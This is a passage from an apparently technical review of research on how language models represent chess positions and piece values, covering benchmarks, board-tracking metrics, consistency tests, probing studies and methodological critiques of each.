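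Their analysis does not compare piece types, so it provides no evidence about piece values. It also covered about 12.5 million pairs of boards, whereas a comparison of five piece types has only ten pairs.

### Why rarity looks like value

The more valuable a piece is, the fewer of them a player usually has at the start of the game. More valuable pieces also tend to be more mobile:

| Piece | Value | Number per side at the start | Average number of moves on an empty board |
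|---|---|---|---|
| Pawn | 1 | 8 | 1.2 |
| Knight | 3 | 2 | 5.3 |
| Bishop | 3 | 2 | 8.8 |
| Rook | 5 | 2 | 14.0 |
| Queen | 9 | 1 | 22.8 |

A rank correlation measures how well two orderings agree, where 1 is perfect agreement and −1 is a perfect reversal. With ties sharing their average rank, the values have the ranks 1, 2.5, 2.5, 4 and 5, and the starting numbers have the ranks 5, 3, 3, 3 and 1. Subtracting the average rank of 3 from each and multiplying the pairs gives a total of −8, so the correlation is

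$$\rho = \frac{-8}{\sqrt{9.5 \times 8}} \approx -0.92$$

Rarer piece types tend to be more valuable, so a network that encoded only rarity would appear to rank the types by value. Training encourages a network to encode rarity, because predicting the next token well depends partly on how common each token is. Mobility is just as hard to separate from value, with a rank correlation of 0.97.

Similarity analysis uses distances as well as order, which can reduce the problem or leave it almost as bad, depending on whether the researcher uses raw numbers or their logarithms. The next table shows how strongly the ten differences in value correlate with the ten differences in starting number.

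| | Starting numbers | Logarithms of starting numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Values | 0.29 | 0.56 |
| Logarithms of values | 0.80 | 0.90 |

The logarithmic version is a realistic possibility. A language model's scores before softmax are log probabilities, up to a constant, so the model may well encode how common something is on a logarithmic scale. A researcher who tried several scales and reported the best match could easily mistake an encoding of rarity for one of value.

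The order of the pieces could also match the scale by chance. There are 120 ways to order five types, and two of them match the scale because the knight and the bishop have the same value, so a random order matches one time in 60. If the researcher also accepts the reverse order, the figure is one in 30. Testing every layer makes a chance match more likely. With 16 layers, the probability of at least one match in the expected direction would be 24% if the layers were independent. Neighbouring layers are usually similar, so the true figure is probably lower, but a match at a single layer is still weak evidence.

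### What a model can learn from how pieces are used

A model that groups moves by piece type doesn't necessarily represent what the pieces are worth. In *You Shall Know a Piece by the Company It Keeps*, Orekhov (2024) trained word2vec on 5.4 million games. Word2vec is an older method that gives each word a vector based on the words that appear near it. Orekhov treated each complete move, such as Rf8f4, as one word, so the method couldn't use the letter R to identify rook moves.

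The ten moves closest to Rf8f4 were all rook moves from f8. The moves closest to Bf1b5 were other bishop moves from f1, to d3, g2, e2 and c4. In plots of all the vectors, moves by the same type of piece also tended to cluster.

These groups probably formed because the moves are alternatives to one another. A player who develops the bishop from f1 chooses one of several squares, and the moves before and after are often similar whichever square the player chooses. A chess transformer can learn the same patterns, so two piece types might have similar vectors because players use them at similar stages of the game. Knights and bishops, which players usually develop early, would then have similar vectors even if the network did not represent their value.

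In PGN, pawn moves have no piece letter, so any measure based on the vectors for piece letters either leaves out pawns or treats them differently from the other types. A general language model will also have learned about the letters K, Q, R, B and N from ordinary text. UCI notation mostly avoids these problems because it uses piece letters only for promotions.

### Separating value from rarity, mobility and letter

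No set of ten distances from ordinary chess can separate these explanations reliably. A researcher could instead train several small move-sequence models from scratch on games with different rules, starting positions or notation. Each change would break one of the usual links:

| Change to the training games | Letters | Starting numbers | Mobility | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the piece letters at random | Change | Same | Same | Same |
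| Replace one knight and one rook per side with queens | Same | Change | Same | Similar |
| Let pawns move sideways | Same | Same | Changes for pawns | Pawns gain |
| Play antichess | Same | Same | Same | Change greatly |

If each side starts with three queens, one knight and one rook, the rank correlation between a piece type's value and its starting count weakens from −0.92 to −0.29. Swapping the letters that stand for the pieces tests whether the model's arrangement of piece types depends on those letters.

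Antichess is a variant in which captures are compulsory and a player wins by losing all their pieces. There is no check or castling, but the pieces otherwise move as they do in ordinary chess. Having more of them is no longer an advantage in itself. If a model trained on antichess still ordered the piece types as pawn, knight, bishop, rook and queen, the order would probably reflect their mobility or rarity rather than their value.

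The researcher would have to measure the values again for each version, since three queens may be worth less than three times as much as one. The fitting method from the AlphaZero studies would work, because it requires only the piece counts and the results of games between strong programs. The researcher could then use differences in value, frequency, mobility and letter together to predict the distances between piece types in all the models. The best measure of frequency would be how often each type moves and how long it stays on the board, because the number of pieces at the start is only a rough guide to either.

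The last step would be to intervene and test whether the model uses the values. In the games with three queens, the researcher could find positions where the opponent has already lost a queen and a pawn can capture either a knight or a bishop, both undefended. The researcher would then edit the model's internal board so that the bishop becomes a queen. Queens are more common than knights in these games but still worth much more, so a model that uses value should now prefer to capture the queen, while one that relies on rarity should prefer the knight. Swapping the knight and the bishop instead would be a useful control, because it also changes the internal board but keeps the choice between two pieces of nearly equal value.

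## What instruction-tuned models' answers show about their grasp of the board

The companies behind the strongest instruction-tuned models don't let outsiders read the activations, so most of the evidence about these models comes from their answers. Their correct answers are harder to interpret than those of a move-sequence model, because many instruction-tuned models now reason in writing before they answer. A model can list the pieces there and refer back to the list, so a correct answer doesn't show that its activations held the whole position before it began to write.

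Wrong answers are also ambiguous, because a model may miscount the squares in a FEN string, calculate badly from a correct board, or put a correct answer in the wrong format. Researchers have designed several tests that each isolate part of the problem.

### gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct

OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a model from 2023, plays chess well without written reasoning. Given the record of a game, it outputs the next move directly, so it has to compute whatever it uses about the position in its activations. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu, 2026) cites an estimate of about 1700 Elo for the model, and other reports put it at about 1800.

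The chess skill of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct more likely comes from pretraining than from instruction tuning. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), a study from OpenAI, reports that GPT-4's pretraining data included chess games in PGN, all by players rated 1800 or higher. If gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct had similar data, a rating of 1700 to 1800 would be unsurprising. Karvonen's far smaller models also learned to play from game records alone, without instruction tuning.

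Where researchers can compare a model before and after tuning for conversation, the tuning seems to reduce its chess ability somewhat. *ChessGPT* (2023) describes base and chat versions of a three-billion-parameter model trained on games, puzzles and writing about chess. The chat version was slightly worse at keeping track of pieces. In *Generalization or Memorization?* (Tang, 2026), the base version found the best move in 27.9% of positions and the chat version in 21.3%.

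The strength of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct is therefore best read as further evidence about models that continue game records. It provides little evidence about what a chat assistant represents when a user pastes in a FEN string and asks a question.

### Questions from the rules to judgement

A rating combines many abilities in one number. Wen, Tang and Anderson (2025), in *ChessQA*, tried to separate them with 3,500 questions in five categories:

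| Category | Questions | Typical task |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | 1,100 | List the pieces or the legal moves, or apply some moves and write the new FEN |
| Motifs | 600 | Find every pin, fork or skewer |
| Short tactics | 900 | Find the best move in a puzzle |
| Position judgement | 500 | Choose the engine's score from five options |
| Semantic | 400 | Choose the comment that fits a move |

Wen and colleagues tested 15 models from 2024 and 2025, without giving them tools. They tested some both with and without extended reasoning, for a total of 23 runs. Scoring was strict, so a list of 30 legal moves with one missing counted as wrong.

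Only four runs scored above 50%, and the best, GPT-5 with reasoning, scored 79.3%. It answered 97% of the structural questions correctly but only 40% of those on position judgement, where guessing would score 20%. The models scored lowest on short tactics, averaging 17.4%.

Reasoning raised scores by 14.7 percentage points on average. Of the three models for which Wen and colleagues give figures, GPT-5 gained the most, rising 35.3 points from only 44.0% without reasoning, compared with gains of 16.8 points for DeepSeek V3.1 and 10.1 for Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 wrote about 9,100 tokens per question with reasoning and 1,200 without. Its 97% on structural questions therefore measures what it can work out in writing, while the scores without reasoning are closer to a test of what its activations represent.

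### Misreading the board

Wen and colleagues give an example in which GPT-5 reasoned correctly about the wrong board. The question asked for skewers, in which a piece attacks a valuable enemy piece with a less valuable one behind it. The sixth rank of the FEN was:

`p2bp1Np`

The sixth rank, written p2bp1Np in FEN, contains, from the a-file, a black pawn, two empty squares, a black bishop, a black pawn, one empty square, a white knight and a black pawn. The knight is therefore on g6, but GPT-5 placed it on f6, as if the 1 before the N were missing.

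A black queen stood on f7 and a knight on g6, and White had pawns on f4 and h5. The correct answer was the skewer along the diagonal from the queen through the knight to the pawn on h5. GPT-5 misplaced the knight by one square, on f6, and instead gave the line down the f-file from the queen through the knight to the pawn on f4. It justified this answer by noting that a knight is worth 3 and a pawn 1, and the line would have been a skewer if the knight had been on f6.

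To see how much such errors matter, Wen and colleagues added a list of the pieces and their squares to the prompt for two weaker models. Claude 3.5 Haiku's score rose from 14.5% to 23.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 24.1% to 31.0%. When they instead changed the format examples in the prompt, the models scored 14.5% and 23.4%, respectively.

Part of this gain may come from copying, because 100 of the questions ask for exactly that list and their prompts may have included it. Copying could account for at most 2.9 percentage points, leaving gains of at least 6.1 and 4.0 points. These models evidently misread many boards. But both still got more than two thirds of the questions wrong when given the list, so misreading explains only some of their failures.

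How much the format matters probably varies by model. In preliminary tests for their work on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, Dionisopoulos and colleagues got similar results with FEN, FEN with spaces between the characters, and a board drawn in text characters.

A better test would be to ask the model for the piece list and the answer to the chess question together, then score the answer only where the list was right. Any remaining errors would have to come from something other than misreading the board.

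### Comparing what is legal on two boards

Converting a game record into FEN tests whether a model can report the position the moves lead to. *ChessGPT* included such a test in 2023 and scored answers by how closely the model's FEN string matched the correct one. Harang, Naradowsky and colleagues (2025) argue in *Tracking World States with Language Models* that this scoring can give a high mark to an unusable board. If the model's board is correct except for a missing king, 63 of the 64 squares are right (98%), but the game could not continue from that position.

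They compare the moves that each board allows. Let *S* be the true position and *S̃* the model's version. Their main measure is

$$p_m = \Pr(\text{a random sequence of } m \text{ legal moves from } \tilde{S} \text{ is also legal from } S)$$

A program samples each sequence by repeatedly choosing a random legal move and playing it on the predicted board. A second measure uses sequences sampled from the true board and checks them on the predicted one, which detects legal moves that the predicted board does not allow.

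Harang and colleagues gave GPT-4o, a model from 2024, the PGN records of 10,000 Lichess games, cut off at lengths from 5 to 50 moves, and asked for the position in FEN. The average *p*₄, a score based on sequences of four moves, was about 0.6 for the shortest records and about 0.015 for the longest. Random boards after five moves scored about 0.0008.

These numbers look more extreme than they are because an error at any of the four steps spoils the sequence. If each move had the same chance of being legal on the true board, that chance would be

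$$0.6^{1/4} \approx 0.88, \qquad 0.015^{1/4} \approx 0.35, \qquad 0.0008^{1/4} \approx 0.17$$

GPT-4o's boards for long games would then allow about one in three correct moves, which is still poor but about twice the rate for random boards.

A single wrong letter in the FEN can also lower *p*₄ from 1 to 0. If GPT-4o places every piece correctly but writes that it is White's turn when it is Black's, none of the moves available to White is legal for Black. The averages don't show how many boards failed for this reason and how many had pieces in the wrong place.

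Harang and colleagues say that a model that fails to write the position has not necessarily lost track of it. They add that the probability of a legal next move stays near one, but they give no figures and don't make clear whether they mean GPT-4o's own moves. If they do, GPT-4o could continue games that it could not describe, which would suggest that it has trouble writing FEN. Asking it for both a move and a FEN after the same games would settle whether this is the case.

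### Rotated, mirrored and recoloured boards

*Beyond Accuracy* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested six models without asking them to describe the board. It changed positions in ways that should have a predictable effect on their evaluation, then checked whether the models' scores changed accordingly. A model that relies on familiar strings or square names should be less consistent than one that works from the relations between the pieces.

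One of their examples has a white king on d2, a white rook on d1 and a black king on d5. White can force checkmate. If White's advantage is *v*, the transformed versions should have these scores from White's point of view:

| Version | King with the rook | Rook | Lone king | Pieces in FEN | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | d2 | d1 | d5 | 8/8/8/3k4/8/8/3K4/3R4 | *v* |
| Rotated by 180° | e7 | e8 | e4 | 4R3/4K3/8/8/4k3/8/8/8 | *v* |
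| Mirrored left to right | e2 | e1 | e5 | 8/8/8/4k3/8/8/4K3/4R3 | *v* |
| Recoloured | d2 | d1 | d5 | 8/8/8/3K4/8/8/3k4/3r4 | −*v* |

In the recoloured version, Black has the rook and the side to move also switches. The rotated FEN is the original string written backwards. A person looking at the rotated board would see the same position from the other side of the table.

Rotating a board with pawns would make them advance in the wrong direction, so Song and colleagues used only positions without pawns in their rotation test. Recolouring a board with pawns also requires flipping it from top to bottom. Otherwise a white pawn on e2 becomes a black pawn on e2, one step from promotion. The paper's instructions for recolouring leave out the flip, though Song and colleagues may have done it.

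The next table shows the average inconsistency in centipawns for models tested in late 2025. The "words" column gives the inconsistency between a model's answers to a FEN and to a prose description of the same position. The last column gives the average difference from Stockfish's evaluation.

| Model | Rotated | Mirrored | Recoloured | Words | Difference from Stockfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
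| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 627 | 196 | 199 | 62 | 330 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2,531 | 181 | 217 | 48 | 362 |
| Kimi K2 Turbo | 726 | 95 | 368 | 36 | 394 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 997 | 235 | 254 | 121 | 443 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 855 | 747 | 777 | 261 | 595 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, no reasoning | 1,047 | 517 | 786 | 476 | 736 |

Song and colleagues conclude from GPT-5.1's average difference of 2,531 centipawns that it has memorised evaluations of ordinary positions and depends on the names of particular squares. The evidence for this is weak. Every model was least consistent on rotation, which was also the only test restricted to boards without pawns. Such boards are often completely winning for one side, and there is no standard score for a winning position. A model might answer +500 for one board and +10,000, meaning "forced mate", for its rotation. Both answers are reasonable, but they differ by 9,500 centipawns.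 If about 27% of GPT-5.1's pairs differed that much and the rest matched perfectly, its average would be 2,531.

The paper also counts how often each model's scores for equivalent positions differed by more than 300 centipawns. GPT-5.1 had 1,544 such cases, compared with 602 for Kimi and 552 for DeepSeek. A few enormous scores could not explain GPT-5.1's higher count, but many winning positions that each received two different winning scores could. Mirroring the same pawnless boards would show whether rotation itself causes the inconsistency. It would also help to report how often each model's scores for equivalent positions favored different sides.

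The mirror test is the closest these experiments come to testing how models treat regions of the board, because mirroring swaps the kingside and queenside. Kimi's evaluations changed by an average of 95 centipawns when the board was mirrored, which suggests that it judges the two sides in much the same way. However, a model that answered "0" to everything would be perfectly consistent, so consistency is stronger evidence when a model is also fairly accurate.

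The paper's main example of inconsistency under recolouring is inconsistent only in the size of the scores, not their sign. In the original position, White can capture the black queen for nothing. Gemini scored that position +8,500 and the recoloured version −30,000. Song and colleagues describe this as a collapse from victory to defeat, but by their own rule the score should change from positive to negative.

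Song and colleagues also asked the models to evaluate 500 illegal positions, such as boards with pawns on the first rank. Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected 96.0% of them, GPT-5.1 90.0% and DeepSeek Chat 44.2%. Without knowing how often each model wrongly rejected legal positions, we can't tell how much these rates reflect knowledge of the rules rather than a general tendency to reject positions.

### Unfamiliar positions

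The rules are the same in every position, so a model that applies them to the board in front of it should not make more illegal moves when the position is strange. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, tested this with 500 positions of each of three kinds:

- familiar positions that had occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of master games
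- positions reached by ten random moves from each side, none of which were in that database
- boards with the two kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares.

The models received each position in FEN and were asked for the strongest move. The answers came from GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5 in September and October 2025, and from Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026. All the models made sharply more illegal moves as the positions became less familiar. On the random boards, the models that used little or no reasoning did no better overall than a program choosing legal moves at random. Reasoning helped, but each extra reasoning token brought a smaller relative gain on unfamiliar boards.

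The comparison with random play is harsher than it sounds. Pleiss and colleagues scored a move by how many centipawns it lost, up to 1,000, and gave every illegal move the full 1,000. The random program never made an illegal move. Suppose it lost 400 centipawns on average. A model with 25% illegal moves, whose legal moves lost only 200, would have the same average:

$$0.25 \times 1000 + 0.75 \times 200 = 400$$

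The model would be choosing much better than chance whenever its move was legal. The rise in illegal moves is therefore the more informative result, as Pleiss and colleagues also say. Even that rise could come partly from misreading the board. Random boards lack the runs of characters found in most games, such as "pppp" for a row of pawns, so a model may miscount their squares more often.

Full games show a similar pattern. *Game Arena* (2026) compared ten leading models, as of February 2026, in games against one another. The weaker ones made many more illegal moves as the games went on. *Mixture of Masters* reports that the prompts in an earlier competition on the same platform contained both the current position in FEN and the moves so far. If the later games used the same kind of prompt, the models did not have to reconstruct the board from the moves, so losing track of a long game cannot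 fully explain the increase in illegal moves. Positions late in a game are also less familiar, which fits Pleiss and colleagues' result.

### What chess training adds

Further training on chess might fill any gaps that general training leaves. It raises scores, but Tang's brittleness tests from May 2026 make it unclear what the higher scores mean. Tang trained KinGPT, a network of only 25 million parameters, to do nothing but output the best move for a position in FEN. The test used 300 puzzles with a forced mate in one, two or three moves, which together contain 600 positions to solve.

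| Model | Help in the prompt | Best move found | Legal moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| RedPajama, 3 billion parameters | None | 1.2% | 19.3% |
| RedPajama | Up to ten tries with feedback from an engine | 21.2% | 95.3% |
| ChessGPT, base version | None | 27.9% | 83.7% |
| ChessGPT, base version | Told how many moves to mate | 30.5% | 81.0% |
| KinGPT, trained on puzzles and engine games | None | 84.6% | 99.5% |
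| KinGPT, trained on engine games only | None | 2.2% | 28.3% |

ChessGPT was trained from RedPajama, so the difference between 1.2% and 27.9% is roughly what its chess training added. Engine feedback closed most of that gap without chess training, but this gain reflects the model and engine working together. The engine rejected illegal and weak moves, so RedPajama only had to propose a good one within ten attempts.

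Telling ChessGPT the evaluation of a position raised its accuracy on Tang's harder mix of puzzles by only 2.6 points, which was not statistically significant. The original ChessGPT paper had reported that the same kind of hint raised accuracy on mate-in-one puzzles from 26.5% to 71.4%, and had treated this as a sign that the model understood the rules. The hint cut the untuned RedPajama's share of legal moves from 19.3% to 3.1%, but raised the share for OpenLLaMA, a similar model, from 5.5% to 20.0%. Since one added sentence can change the share of legal moves this much, a single prompt is a poor test of whether a model knows the rules.

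Tang concludes that pattern matching largely explains the success of chess-trained language models. KinGPT's results do show that a model can score highly on puzzles without a general verbal understanding of chess. But KinGPT may still have a useful internal representation of the board. It made legal moves in 99.5% of positions without a list of moves to choose from, and Tang did not examine its activations.

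The failure of the version trained on engine games is also hard to interpret. It had about 55,000 positions to learn from, while the puzzle version had 13.3 million. It trained on 25 billion characters, so it saw each position thousands of times and may have memorised them. A fairer comparison would use the same number of positions from games and from puzzles.

Larger specialised models have the same difficulty. *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation* (2026) presents C1-4B, a four-billion-parameter model trained to explain its moves. C1-4B found the first move in 48.1% of puzzles on 20 themes. Tang reports that KinGPT did better on the same themes, though with a different sample of puzzles. General models had improved quickly by then. In the C1-4B paper's tests, GPT-5 solved all the back-rank mate puzzles and 68% of the defensive-move puzzles, while Claude 3.5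 Haiku solved 8% of each.

Dionisopoulos and colleagues studied which kind of chess training works best. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on examples and then used reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers. The tasks were to play a move, pick the best or worst of five moves, and list one piece's legal moves.

Training the model on simple questions about the board, such as which piece attacks a square, gave no clear advantage over training it on another model's successful answers. Two other kinds of data worked better, one giving the best move for each position and the other giving the best line of four to six individual moves, followed by the change in the engine's score. Dionisopoulos and colleagues suggest that a model can't learn to choose strong moves without also learning about the board. Their best model outperformed gpt-oss-120b, a much larger open model from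 OpenAI, on several tests.

Training on single best moves and training on lines of play led to similar playing strength. After reinforcement learning, however, the model trained on best moves often wrote reasoning that did not match the move it chose, while the model trained on lines of play gave reasoning consistent with its moves. Reinforcement learning also reduced false statements about the board. A tuned model can therefore play a good move while describing the position wrongly, or describe the position well but make little use of that description when choosing a move.

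## What is known about chess inside instruction-tuned models

Anyone can download the weights of general models such as Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral, so researchers could train probes on their activations, as Karvonen did on small chess models. A search in October 2026 found no study that had done this for the contents of squares, board regions or piece values, though one may exist. The evidence it did find is indirect.

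The computing required may be part of the reason. Karvonen first considered fine-tuning Llama 7B or OpenLlama 3B on chess games, but trained small models from scratch instead to save on computing.

Some researchers have instead inferred what general models know from how well they perform at chess. *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B on chess with reinforcement learning and took the results as evidence that language models have little internal knowledge of the game. Performance scores can't establish what the activations contain. Three projects from 2026 come closer to examining the activations, but none measures how well a general model represents the board.

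### Which moves open models find probable

Parfenova (2026), in *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?*, looked at the probabilities that open models give to moves, which can reveal preferences that a single written answer hides. The prompt gave an endgame puzzle in FEN and asked for the best move in UCI. Parfenova then scored each candidate move *m* by adding up the log probabilities of its tokens:

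$$\text{score}(m) = \sum_k \log p(t_k \mid \text{prompt}, t_1, \ldots, t_{k-1})$$

For most puzzles, the candidate moves were the puzzle's solution, Stockfish's choice, a language model's suggestion and some other legal moves. On 50 puzzles, Parfenova scored every legal move.

| Model | Candidates | Puzzles | Solution ranked first | Solution in top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Selected moves | 200 | 24.5% | 55.5% |
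| Llama-3.1-70B | Selected moves | 200 | 28.5% | 57.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | All legal moves | 50 | 16–18% | 36–42% |

The results for selected moves may be only slightly better than chance. If a list has six moves, a random order puts the solution first 17% of the time and in the top three 50% of the time, with an average rank of 3.5. The solution's average rank was 3.46 for Qwen and 3.35 for Llama. If the lists were longer, the same results would be further above chance.

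The ranking of all legal moves is probably better than chance. In a position with 20 legal moves, a random order would put the solution first 5% of the time and in the top three 15% of the time. But the model could beat those figures without representing the board accurately, for example by favouring pawn moves to the last rank, which often win endgames. The test also can't show whether the model knows which moves are legal, because it only offers legal ones.

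Parfenova also moved one king or pawn in each of 25 puzzles, and the models' most probable move changed in every altered version. The models therefore respond to small changes in a FEN string, but they may not interpret those changes correctly, since a model that misread both strings could also change its answer.

Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-70B each come in base and instruction-tuned versions, and Parfenova's description of the scoring doesn't specify which were used. The results therefore can't show what instruction tuning changes.

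### The correct move from layer to layer

For 20 of the puzzles, Parfenova applied the models' final output matrix to the activations after each layer, as Davis and Sukthankar had done with a move-sequence model. The average log probability of the solution rose from −47.59 after the first layer to −21.46 after the last in Llama, and from −48.26 to −17.64 in Qwen.

These numbers can be compared with random guessing. If a move takes four tokens and the vocabulary has 150,000, guessing every token at random would give the move a log probability of −47.7, so the first layer's output is about as informative as a random guess. Choosing two different squares at random would give each move a log probability of −8.3, because there are 4,032 such pairs. Even the last layers give the solution a log probability far below −8.3.

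The models probably gave most of their probability to text other than a bare UCI move, such as a space or a move in another notation. They were probably not just confident in a different move, because in the test on 200 puzzles the top candidate's log probability was on average only about two higher than the solution's.

Much of the rise across the layers could then come from the models predicting that a chess move comes next, which requires no information about the board. Parfenova acknowledges that better prediction of move syntax may explain part of the rise, and that the final output matrix can misread the activations in earlier layers. Tracking a few inferior legal moves in the same way would help show whether the rise depends on the position. If the solution's score rose much more than theirs, the later layers would have to contain information specific to the position.

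### Whether explanations reveal the basis for a move

Parfenova tested whether a model's written explanations could be an easier way to find out what it represents. GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, chose a move in each of the 200 puzzles and explained it. Parfenova then removed explicit mentions of moves from the explanations and asked the same model to guess the move from the position and the edited text. Its guess matched its original choice in 38–40% of cases, depending on the style of explanation, but matched the puzzle's solution in only 6–9%.

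The explanations therefore fit the model's own move much better than they fit the correct one. But GPT-4.1-mini might have chosen the same move again even without an explanation. When Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-32B guessed instead, they recovered the original move in only 6–10% of cases.

Parfenova tested these two models with different information on 50 puzzles. The table shows how often they recovered GPT-4.1-mini's move:

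| Information given | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Position only | 4.7% | 0.7% |
| Position and edited explanation | 7.3% | 2.0% |
| Position and explanation of another puzzle | 0.7% | 1.3% |
| Position and full explanation | 68.0% | 73.7% |

The edited explanations helped so little that the difference could be due to chance. Nearly all the useful information was in the moves that Parfenova had removed. (Both models often failed to give a readable move, which counted as a failure and lowered most of these figures.)

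Irrelevant explanations can also change which moves a model prefers. When Parfenova added a short explanation of a different puzzle to the prompt, Qwen2.5-32B ranked the solution among its top three moves in 26% of puzzles, down from 42%. A probe of an instruction-tuned model should therefore read the activations before the model writes any reasoning, because that text could also affect its preferences.

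### Silent reasoning in Qwen3-14B

*The Weight of Silence* (Kshirsagar, 2026) examined activations in a general model directly, but to study silent reasoning rather than how the model represents the board. A model that reasons in writing turns its last-layer activation into a token, then reads that token as its next input. In silent reasoning, the model takes the activation itself as its next input. The activation could in principle carry more information than one token, such as several candidate moves at once.

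Kshirsagar fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on 12,002 positions in FEN, each with a good move and an explanation in five sections. Further training replaced the first two sections with four silent steps, and the model still wrote the other three before giving its move. Finally, reinforcement learning rewarded the model for legal moves, with higher rewards for better ones. On 100 test positions, the model chose a legal move 38% of the time after fine-tuning, 48% after the training with silent steps and 61% after reinforcement learning. The final model matched Stockfish's first choice in only 9% of positions, which by Kshirsagar's estimate is no better than choosing legal moves at random.

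Kshirsagar compared the activations of the silent steps across different boards to find out whether they contained information about the position. The average cosine similarity was about 0.99 both before and after reinforcement learning. The four steps on a single board were much less alike, with similarities of 0.31 to 0.64. The model had learned a sequence of four different vectors that was nearly the same for every position.

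Kshirsagar also tried to decode these vectors with a Jacobian lens. The simpler method that Parfenova used multiplies an activation *h* by the output matrix *U*, as if *h* came from the last layer. The Jacobian lens first converts it with a matrix *J*, which estimates how a change in that layer's activation would affect the last one:

$$\text{simple lens: } Uh, \qquad \text{Jacobian lens: } UJh$$

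Kshirsagar first tested the lens on ordinary written chess reasoning. At layer 28 of 40, it identified the piece that the text was about to name roughly 94% of the time, compared with about 0% for the simple lens. When Kshirsagar applied the same lens to the silent steps, it returned mostly incoherent words, much the same for every board.

The 94% figure shows that the lens can detect a word the model is about to write, not where the pieces are. It covers only five piece types because Qwen's tokenizer splits "rook" into several tokens, which the lens can't read. Kshirsagar didn't try to read the names of squares, which the tokenizer breaks up even more.

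### Why similar vectors don't mean that the board is missing

A cosine similarity of 0.99 still leaves room for information about the board. Suppose each vector consists of a part shared by all boards, with length 10, and a part specific to one board, with length 1. If the specific parts are at right angles to the shared part and to one another, the similarity between two boards is

$$\frac{10^2}{10^2 + 1^2} \approx 0.99$$

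A linear probe could recover the position from the part of the vectors that differs between boards. Subtracting the average vector before comparing boards, or training a probe for each square, would show whether the silent steps contain information about the position.

Even if they do, the model hardly uses it. Kshirsagar replaced the vectors in the four silent steps and counted the legal moves:

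| Content of the four steps | Legal before reinforcement learning | Legal after |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own vectors | 48% | 58% |
| One average vector from 30 other boards | 48% | 58% |
| Random vectors of the same length | 48% | 60% |
| Steps removed | 44% | 57% |
| Padding tokens | 39% | 53% |
| Zeros | 1% | 9% |

The 58% and the earlier 61% come from the same model, and Kshirsagar attributes the difference to small numerical variations between runs. Random vectors did no harm, so the collapse with zeros probably occurred because zeros were unlike any input in the model's training.

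These results suggest that the model represents at least part of the position outside the silent steps. With random vectors in those steps, it still made legal moves in 60% of positions, while picking two squares at random would very rarely give a legal move. The information must have come from the FEN string in the prompt. The string's tokens have their own activations at every layer, and the model can attend to them while it writes the remaining sections and the move.

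Two of the model's mistakes, which Kshirsagar prints in full, support this explanation. In both, the model wrongly declared checkmate in nearly identical words, changing only the attacking piece and its square. Kshirsagar concludes that the model was filling in a memorised template, but the piece and square were right both times. In the second example, the model correctly identified a white rook on h7 even though the average vector had replaced the silent steps. The FEN string records that rook as seven empty squares followed by R.

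The original Qwen3-14B had a cosine similarity of 0.874 between boards, and the version fine-tuned on written explanations had 0.812. Kshirsagar cautions that neither model had learned to take its own activations as input, so these values may partly reflect an unfamiliar task. The study also covers only one base model, with one training run per version. It used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged, so training all the weights might give different results.

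### A language model that reads Leela's activations

Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, instead used a separate chess model to supply a general language model with a representation of the board. Their system, QUEEN, connects a 240-million-parameter version of Leela to SmolLM3-3B, an instruction-tuned model with little or no specific chess training. Leela receives the position, and trained connections pass its activations to the language model.

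The connections are extra attention layers, placed before every second layer of SmolLM3 for most of its depth. Each one changes the language model's activation *d* using Leela's activations *e* for the 64 squares:

$$d' = d + \tanh(\alpha)\,\text{Attention}(d, e)$$

The number α starts at zero, so the connection has no effect at first. Training then adjusts α and the attention weights. Early layers of Leela feed early layers of SmolLM3, and later layers feed later ones.

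In the first stage of training, Bhaskar and colleagues left both networks unchanged and trained only the connections, along with vectors for 76 new tokens that stand for the 64 squares and the 12 kinds of piece. SmolLM3's own tokenizer splits square names inconsistently, and words such as "bishop" and "knight" have meanings outside chess that could interfere.

The training questions began with the current board, such as which pieces are on the g-file, and moved on to legal moves, captures and attacks. Some questions added a sequence of one to eight moves and asked about the position that would follow. Bhaskar and colleagues repeated this stage with two other language models:

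| Language model | Pieces now | Pieces after the moves | Moves and attacks now | Moves and attacks after the moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 99.97% | 99.97% | 98.97% | 96.07% |
| Qwen3-4B | 99.80% | 99.87% | 98.42% | 96.83% |
| Gemma3-4B | 99.04% | 98.51% | 95.47% | 79.78% |

The 99.97% for the current board shows that trained connections can carry this information from Leela into a frozen language model, which can then express it in words. Leela receives the position as input, so its activations were bound to contain it. The result doesn't show that SmolLM3 represented the board on its own.

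The questions about future positions are more interesting because Leela receives only the current board, not the extra moves, so something after Leela has to update the position. That could be SmolLM3's existing layers or the connections, which have about 470 million trained weights, over a thousand times as many as a full set of linear probes on one of Karvonen's models. Connecting the same layers to an untrained language model would help show how much of the updating the connections can do alone.

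The questions about the current board also cover each side's total material, with answers such as 39 points against 34. Correct totals are no evidence that SmolLM3 or Leela represents piece values, because the training answers supply those values. The same is true of a probe for the material balance.

### The same board given as text

Bhaskar and colleagues also tested a version that did not use Leela and instead received a written list of every piece and its square. Both versions went through the same sequence of questions and then trained on about 8,400 explanations by GPT-5.6 Sol, a much larger OpenAI model. On 1,000 puzzles, the version with Leela avoided a serious mistake on its first move 73.9% of the time, compared with 9.7% for the version with the list. In full games, the version with the list got the same rating as a model that had lost all 32 of its games.

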